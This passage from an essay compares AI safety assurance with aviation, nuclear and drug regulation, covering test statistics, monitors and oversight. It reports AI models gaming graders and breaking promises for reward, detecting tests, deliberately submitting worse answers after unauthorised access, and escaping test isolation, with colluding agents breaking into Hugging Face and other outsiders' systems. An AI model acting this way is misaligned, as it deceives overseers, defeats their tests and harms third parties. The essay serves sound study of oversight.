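The industry is meanwhile writing the missing means of compliance. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first task was to list why existing standards could not be relied on for AI, according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The committee's standard for machine learning, ED-324, builds heavily on DO-178C. Regulators are expected to accept it, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025),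 a paper on AI hardware for aircraft. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026, and in early December the standard was still a draft. A study of what it lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Seven years of work by manufacturers and regulators have not quite produced an accepted method for networks that do one job and never change. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project, concludes that assurance and certification need significant advances before machine learning can go into safety-critical systems. One technique the project studied is run-time assurance. Typically, a simple program that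 engineers can verify in the ordinary way monitors the neural network and takes over if the aircraft approaches a limit, so the safety argument rests mainly on the simple program.

Regulators do not yet allow neural networks whose failure could bring down an airliner. They allow less critical uses if the company provides evidence proportionate to the risk, and they do not waive that requirement because the technology is new.

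In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They want governments to make society better able to absorb and recover from harm, and they distrust drastic controls on AI development. They also doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, since the same output may be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. On this view, each airline, hospital and bank should demand evidence that its own uses of AI are safe, and a plan for aligning the model in general matters much less.

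Aviation supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the first point. Neural networks have improved enormously since 2019, yet no airliner depends on one to stay in the air. But this works because an aircraft must be certified before it can carry passengers. Criminals who use a model to write malware don't apply for certification, and neither do companies that use a model for their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is strongest for uses that regulators already control, but an alignment plan mostly concerns other uses.

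### Oklo and the worst credible accident

In March 2020 Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied for a combined licence to build and operate a very small fast reactor, the Aurora, at Idaho National Laboratory. Heat pipes would carry heat out of the core without pumps. Because the application covered both construction and operation, Oklo had to submit the complete design at the start and could not postpone open safety questions, as it could have done if it had applied only for a construction permit.

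NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) gives the agency's account of what followed. The staff found so many gaps in the application that they could not set a review schedule. They would usually have told Oklo to fill the gaps first, but instead they created a two-step review that began with five months on a few basic questions.

The application failed on two of those questions: what the worst credible accident was, and which parts of the plant had to work to keep people safe. Oklo used its own new methods to answer both, and concluded that the reactor needed no equipment of the strictest safety grade to control the chain reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. This could conceivably be true of such a small reactor, but the NRC could not see how Oklo had reached its results.

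The agency asked for more information in September 2020, and in December Oklo asked it to pause the review. In July 2021 the company submitted two reports on its general methods. The staff found that they described concepts but gave no procedure another engineer could repeat, and thought the October revisions added nothing of substance. On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied the application. In a press release the same day, the NRC (2022) stressed that it had made no finding about whether the design was safe and that Oklo could apply again.

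The NRC was telling Oklo "not yet". It did not object to the design being new, and it was willing to consider new methods, but it insisted that Oklo answer the question Teller's committee had put to reactor designers in 1947. TerraPower, whose reactor is also unusual, answered that question well enough to get its construction permit for Kemmerer.

Oklo later returned to the NRC for preliminary talks about a much larger design cooled by liquid sodium, and broke ground in Idaho in September 2025. By then the Department of Energy had selected the project for a pilot programme in which the department authorizes reactors itself. The department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so this partly revives the arrangement that Congress ended when it split up the AEC. One agency's refusal constrains an applicant less if the applicant can go to another, and an AI company that could move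 its work abroad would have a similar choice.

### When nobody can meet the demand

Suppose the maturity reading is right about the present, and no developer can show that a superhuman AI would be safe. Then no developer would get permission. To conclude that governments should drop the requirement to show safety, one must also assume that people are better off with the system than without it, even though nobody can show that it is safe.

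No manufacturer of systems that learn in flight can currently provide the assurance that passenger flights would require. The FAA has not responded by exempting these systems. They stay out of airliners while researchers work on the problem, and the FAA accepts that the public loses whatever benefit they would have brought.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same position on AI as a whole. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare current AI research to alchemy, in which people got results without knowing why. They also point to reactors and space probes that failed disastrously even though engineers understood them far better than anyone understands AI. They agree with the maturity reading that AGI is immature and that nobody can meet a serious demand for assurance, but they draw the opposite conclusion and want an international agreement to stop work on superintelligence.

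LeCun can supply the missing premise, because he expects the early failures of AI to be limited and correctable. Others might supply it by arguing that a rival country will build the system anyway, or that the medical benefits of AI are too great to delay. These are serious arguments, but they are about the drawbacks and benefits of AI, and the history of regulation supports them very little. That history doesn't prove Yudkowsky and Soares right either, because in every case in the table, people survived to learn from the failures.

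In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough to see what needs changing. By the time they know, it is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. The maturity reading emphasizes the first problem and tends to leave out the second. Justice Douglas was worried about the second when he wrote about the momentum of a company that has already built its reactor.

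Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to look hard for signs of error, rather than to regulate as early as possible. A detailed technical standard for AI would do badly by this test, since it would probably be out of date within a year or two. A duty to submit a written plan and keep revising it does much better, because it costs little compared with building a large model, and a government can drop it if it turns out to be useless. The 1938 wording about methods "reasonably applicable" has a similar advantage.

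A developer can also write an alignment plan now, since a plan may leave problems unsolved. The complaint that nobody can meet the demand applies only to a full assurance argument for a superhuman system. A government that demands such an argument today is imposing a temporary ban and should openly defend it as one.

### How mature alignment research is

Developers have a great deal of operating experience with current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems now inform decisions that affect billions of people every day. It is less clear how much of this experience will carry over to much stronger models. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because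 the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the good record so far is weak evidence about later, more capable models.

Tested models of failure are only beginning to appear. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", in a statement of priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. Attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in May *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that training older models to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehaviour on a rather different test, in which the model itself faced a fictional dilemma. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score but didn't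 improve the results of separate audits. Researchers can measure these differences after training, but they can't yet reliably predict them.

Some researchers are trying to model how AI training can go wrong. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread in a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as pursuing reward for its own sake. Other researchers can test this prediction and could show it to be wrong, which is how a model of failure starts to become useful. Aircraft engineers had theories of metal fatigue long before the Comet, but they needed water-tank tests to find out how badly they had applied them.

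There is no accepted way to show that an AI model is aligned. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for independent audits of AI companies. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important. They judge the two highest levels not yet feasible and recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a general baseline. The levels measure how far to trust an audit, and a trustworthy audit could still find that nobody knows whether a model is aligned. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

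Alignment research works best on failures that people can survive and study. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, took versions of one model from different stages of its training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The experiment put nobody in danger, and other researchers can repeat it. It shows that this kind of work is possible, as Christiano expected, but it doesn't settle Yudkowsky's worry about the first system strong enough to take over.

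Alignment researchers in late 2026 have far more operating experience than reactor designers had in 1947, but much less theory. The biggest gap is in estimating the worst case. Teller's committee could get an estimate of the worst plausible accident in terms of radioactive material, wind and distance. An AI developer can describe a catastrophe in words, but has no agreed way to calculate how large it could be or what would contain it.

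## How much testing can show about rare failures

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have roughly settled how rare a disaster should be, or how many people should try a product before it goes on sale, though few of these figures are law. The target failure rates for aircraft and reactors are too low to confirm by testing the finished product, so regulators also rely on other evidence. AI developers have less of that evidence and depend more on tests, which are hard to trust when a model may detect that it is being tested.

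### Law, guidance and targets

The American rule for airliners requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single fault, but it doesn't define "extremely improbable" with a number. The familiar figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which does not have the force of law. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a manufacturer can't satisfy the rule by calculating a probability below that figure.

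British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

These are rough guesses about the accidents of the time, but the FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe. The figure is also less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a failure this rare would still have about a one in ten chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

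The usual target for American reactors is a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC left this figure out of its 1986 safety goals, although one commissioner suggested it in separate remarks. The agency's advisory committee proposed it as a subsidiary objective in 1987 (NRC 1997). In 2000 the NRC commissioners declined to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right. A stricter figure, one large release of radioactive material per million years of operation, began as a guideline that the commissioners proposed for study. The safety goals apply to reactors in general, and NRC policy is not to decide individual licences by them.

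The radiation dose limit for design-basis accidents is legally binding. The new Part 53 rules also require applicants to use what Morgan Lewis calls comprehensive risk metrics, but companies can tailor these to their own designs, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*.

Drug law sets no maximum rate of side effects. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening, a 1994 international guideline, ICH E1, suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken the drug before approval. That total includes 300 to 600 people who take it for six months and 100 who take it for a year. The FDA adopted these numbers as guidance.

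Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, while AI companies mostly govern themselves. An agency that wanted to set a threshold for AI would have to work out how anyone could show that a model meets it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

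(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The product's true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tester can't tell from the clean record alone.

| Evidence, with no failures | 95% upper bound | In practice |
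|---|---|---|
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion per hour | 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years |
| 30,000 reactor-years | 1 in 10,000 per year | The world's roughly 440 power reactors would need almost 70 years |
| 3,000 patients | 1 in 1,000 | Among a million later patients, 1,000 could have the side effect |
| 1 million AI test episodes | 3 in a million | At a billion uses a day, the model could fail 3,000 times a day |

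The drug guideline uses the same arithmetic. If 100 people take a drug for a year and none has a serious reaction, the guideline treats 3% as the highest plausible yearly rate of such reactions.

Whether 3,000 AI failures a day would be tolerable depends on how serious they are. Giving 3,000 people a bad recipe would do little harm. But if a single failure would be a catastrophe, and a developer wanted to expect no more than one in ten years at a billion uses a day, it would need about 11 trillion tests without a failure.

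A developer who fixes a failure found in testing can't simply add new test results to the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so the earlier results no longer fully apply. This is a problem for AI because retraining a model to remove one unwanted behaviour can change others.

### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to observe rare failures in flight software by testing. If a system just meets a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

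They then examined two shortcuts. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and extend the curve. In one experimental program, the rate dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six bugs. On the same curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Further testing brings smaller improvements because common bugs show up early and rare ones don't. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a command and control system, where testing for almost 12 times as long made the average time to failure less than four times as long. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

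The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others no matter who writes the program.

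Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could show, at the level required, that software versions fail independently. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours on average, testers who watched them for 100 years would probably never see it happen.

The same problem affects proposals to have AI models check one another, as in the plan OpenAI published in 2022. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses one bad action in 100 in testing. The rate of undetected misbehavior is one in a million or less only if the monitor does at least as well on the bad actions that the model actually takes. Two models trained on similar text may well have the same blind spots.

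Littlewood and Strigini considered how confident a failure-free test should make someone in a program. Someone with no prior opinion about the program, who sees it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. This person would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of running for another billion. Anyone who reaches that confidence after a shorter test must have started out nearly as confident, and needs to justify that initial confidence.

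A good development method might seem to provide the justification. If a method has produced *n* successful products in *n* attempts, and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that the next product will also succeed is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another success after ten successes in a row is 11/12, or about 92%, well short of near certainty. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate extremely high reliability in complex software.

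In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their conclusion, although computers had become fast enough to make very long simulated tests practical. AI developers benefit from this even more, since they can run a million test episodes far more easily than an airline can fly a million hours. But they then have to establish that the simulation is accurate and that the method for checking each result is reliable.

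Littlewood and Strigini disliked how some engineers had cited the 1993 argument to defend certifying software without numbers. They thought regulators should admit when the evidence supports only limited confidence. Regulators could then keep the system out of service or openly accept a higher risk, which is a political decision. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

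### What regulators use instead

Engineers deal with rare hardware failures by breaking them down into more common ones. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Nobody could observe a rate that low directly, but running 100 pumps for about four months without a failure would confirm the rate for a single pump.

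Aircraft engineers, like reactor engineers, have to look for shared causes of failure. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also rejects any design in which a single fault could be catastrophic, however small the calculated probability.

Engineers can learn a lot about a physical structure from a few severe tests, because a beam that holds twice the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected load. Software lacks this continuity, as Littlewood and Strigini note, so a program can handle enormous inputs and still fail on an ordinary one.

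For software and other complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts evidence about how the developers worked. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development records because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Drug regulators accept much weaker bounds than aviation regulators and keep looking for side effects after approval.

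AI developers are poorly placed to use these substitutes. They have no physical theory from which to calculate how often a model will misbehave. They can add monitors, but shared blind spots limit how much these help. Nobody has yet built a superhuman AI safely, so a developer who relies on a good process has to put *n* = 0 into the formula, which gives one half only because there is no track record to go on.

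This partly supports the maturity reading, because experience and theory let regulators accept claims that tests could never support. But regulators can also ask for evidence that doesn't quantify the probability of failure, as they do for flight-control software.

### Tests that don't resemble use

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws trials at random from the situations in which people will use the product. This is difficult even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from its record at another.

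Language models are sensitive to differences that a person would ignore. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in syntax. A developer can reduce this problem by testing many versions of each request and taking test cases from real use.

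That remedy doesn't work if the system can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. The laboratories measured the emissions correctly, but their results were almost useless for judging what the cars emitted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, whereas an AI model might acquire it in training without anyone intending it.

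Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

If the model recognises 99% of a million tests, a clean record provides only as much evidence as 10,000 tests it doesn't recognise. The bound rises to three in 10,000, so at a billion uses a day the model could fail up to 300,000 times a day. If it recognises every test, the tests set no bound, and running more of the same kind doesn't help. The tester usually doesn't know *r*.

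Drug researchers often hide from patients and doctors who is receiving the placebo, because expectations can affect the results. AI developers similarly have to hide from a model that it is being tested, and this gets harder as models get better at detecting clues.

### Models that aim to please the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, and ordinary tests can't distinguish such a model from one with the intended aims. In a July 2026 experiment, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart.

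*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of the same model were trained on opposite sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the second, these preferences were reversed. The researchers gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise and the second should keep it. If it follows the leadership, the copies should do the opposite.

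Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe the statement, or might treat it as a test. In one transcript that the researchers selected as an illustration, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did that, and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

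| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test with such a grader would have shown a large improvement, even though the late version was also more willing to break a promise for reward.

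The researchers found a similar trend in 14 coding tests that used mostly harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. The grader's influence grew during training, while behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve a grader changed little. They also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned in training to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model.

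The promise task shows how good test results could depend on the model's beliefs about the test. It doesn't show that the released version of o3 would break 87% of its promises, because the versions tested were unfinished, the beliefs were artificial, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation, so a model might seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

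Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. In tests aimed at this behaviour, the two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case Anthropic documented in which its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A tester who saw only the score would have learned very little about the model.

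Training against bad behaviour may not solve this, since a model can learn what graders dislike in a given setting without its aims changing. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

The method is more encouraging. The researchers in the o3 experiment used a few hundred samples per measurement and found something that a million ordinary honesty tests could have missed, because they changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. For much the same reason, investigators learned more about the Comet from testing one cabin in a water tank than from the aircraft's earlier clean record.

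### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl, a computer scientist and a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to apply aviation's numerical thresholds to AI. In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and defines the range of conditions the system must handle. In the second, a developer or independent body samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is below the threshold.

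One example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to spot pedestrians. The authority allows one failure in a billion hours and divides this allowance among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. Testers take photographs that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies of each. For every copy, they record the network's highest confidence score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the testers can calculate how often a wrong answer would outscore the correct one. They then average the results over many photographs and add a margin of error.

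The proposal has several advantages. It separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how much risk there is. Anyone can repeat the test, and the testers don't need to see inside the model. After an update, they can repeat it and compare the result with the same threshold.

But Levy and Perl describe no measured results for the braking system, and one in a billion looks out of reach. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for the margin of error. To get the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the testers would need

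*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

photographs. At a million a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Simply counting failures would be far cheaper, because 4.6 billion independent trials without one would support the same claim.

Using the bell curve for each photograph also means relying on its far edge, where the testers have no data. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 1,000 altered copies would rarely contain a score more than four standard deviations away. The testers can check only that the scores fit the middle of the curve. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation in 1993.

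Levy and Perl acknowledge several other weaknesses in their method. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw, the authority might define the conditions badly, and a certificate is void once conditions differ from those tested. When the method is applied to language models with random typing errors, the scores often don't fit the bell curve, which removes the formal guarantee. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That is impressive for everyday purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

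The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks, because the method treats failures as random events. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test doesn't fail at random either, so it could qualify for a certificate under the rules and still be less safe than people would conclude from it.

The approach could work well for narrow systems with more modest thresholds. People can reliably check, for example, whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. Nobody can grade a model's outputs for alignment as reliably, and the model might have learned to produce whatever its graders approve of.

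## When the danger begins before deployment

A certificate earned before release protects the public only if development and testing are harmless. A product may be able to harm people outside the team building it years before anyone can buy it. That risk begins when the first volunteer takes a drug, when a reactor starts up with fuel inside, or when an aircraft first takes off. Developers need a regulator's clearance before each of these steps and again before commercial use.

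### Permission for a first flight

An aircraft company can't show that a new design is safe without flying it, and it can't legally fly the aircraft without some kind of certificate. In the United States, the company applies for an experimental certificate. The first purpose listed in the federal rule, *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, includes testing new design concepts.

The application is short. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the company states the purpose of the experiment, the estimated number of flights or the time required, and the areas it will fly over. It usually attaches drawings or photographs. The FAA can also inspect the aircraft and ask for anything else it needs to protect the public.

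*Aircraft having experimental certificates* sets limits on the certificate. The company may not carry passengers or cargo for money. The aircraft must stay inside an assigned area until the company has shown that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every manoeuvre it will perform, and that it has no hazardous features. Another rule, quoted in an FAA letter, keeps it away from densely populated areas and busy airways unless the agency makes an exception.

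Before test flights, the FAA wants to be sure that few people will be underneath if the aircraft turns out to be unsafe. It doesn't demand proof that the aircraft is safe, because the company uses the flights to find out. On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test at Roswell, New Mexico. All four people on board died, and nobody on the ground was hurt. The wing had stalled at a lower angle than the engineers predicted. Federal investigators found that the aircraft had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights, and that Gulfstream had continued testing without properly establishing why.

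Distance protects bystanders from a test flight because an aircraft can only fall so far from where it was flying. Distance would not protect anyone from a test that could harm everyone on Earth, a possibility that worried a few physicists in 1942.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Edward Teller, who later led the first American reactor safety committee, suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, it would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe doubted this at once, but Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, was alarmed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

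Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos. The best-known account of the answer is a report numbered LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared two rates at each temperature. The nuclei gain energy by fusing, but they also pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away as light, and air is so transparent that the light escapes. The safety factor is

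energy lost per second / energy gained per second

If it stays above one at every temperature, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists chose values that exaggerated the danger. In the more pessimistic version, they assumed that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction and that every reaction had a high energy yield. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, at about 1.6, just above 100 billion degrees.

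No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. A bomb that could would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a heated region that large, escaping light would collide with hot electrons and carry away more energy, a process called Compton scattering.

The real margin was much larger than 1.6 because the calculation used assumptions that overstated the danger. The physicists still concluded only that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe was less guarded in a 1991 interview, quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, saying that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

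This is the best precedent for demanding assurance before a single irreversible test, but it has flaws. The physicists did the essential calculations before the first nuclear explosion, but LA-602, their account of them, dates from 1946, the year after. They also worked in secret, and no outside regulator could have refused permission.

In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted energy, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Konopinski's team had guarded against underestimating a reaction in this way by assuming that nitrogen was very reactive, though they could not completely rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn.

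### Three in a million

The novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculation came out slightly lower. People later repeated this threshold as Compton's estimate of the chance.

LA-602 gives no probability. Its safety factor compares amounts of energy, and turning it into odds requires judging how likely the physics is to be wrong. Bethe publicly rejected the story in 1976, but the number kept circulating. Clark (2001) recalled in an email discussion having also heard "3 parts in a million", but couldn't remember where. The number is weak evidence even of what Compton thought, and no evidence of the actual risk.

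The threshold would also have been lenient. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, proposed that AI companies calculate a comparable number: the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system. He thought it was not enough for companies to feel good about their prospects. He called the number the Compton constant and estimated it at about 90%.

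The proposal drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to supervise or catch the other, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. They then calculated how often supervision would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the original supervisor. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about one point in 11 games on average. Even with the best chain of intermediate supervisors, each overseeing a somewhat stronger model, supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

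These results are useful, but using them to estimate the probability of losing control requires assumptions that no experiment has settled. These include which game resembles real supervision, whether the system would try to escape, how many attempts it would get, and what else would stand in its way. Konopinski's team knew which quantities to compare, and a physicist who disagreed with their value for nitrogen could propose measuring it. AI developers have no accepted theory for deciding which quantities to compare.

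A company ordered to calculate a Compton constant today could get almost any answer by varying its assumptions, and the figure might then circulate without its reasoning, as Compton's did. The reasoning would be more useful to a regulator than the figure. The regulator could ask a developer to choose assumptions that exaggerate the danger, as the physicists did, and to name the measurements that would change the developer's conclusion.

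### Models that harmed outsiders during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools, on isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. They got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. A safety review required only before release would not have applied to this model.

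The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and gained extensive control over some of Hugging Face's servers. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off cheating as legitimate work. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the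 company's safeguards and the extent of the damage.

As at Gulfstream, there had been warnings. Agents first reached the internet without permission in May, during training. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise its significance, and the tests resumed. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the breach only about a week after it happened, when Hugging Face had already announced it.

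OpenAI had also protected its public products better than its tests. Evaluators often remove safeguards to see what a model can do without them. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't monitoring these tests. OpenAI paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

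Government testers had a similar problem that month. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with internet access and some safety filters turned off, according to its *Incident Report*. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which lists 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two tests. The actions targeted real people and organisations, but they failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. A regulator that requires dangerous-capability tests before release may therefore expose people to the danger sooner, unless it also ensures that the tests are contained.

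Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One case occurred in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company suspended some training and tests after the first three cases came to light, and had resumed most of that work by September.

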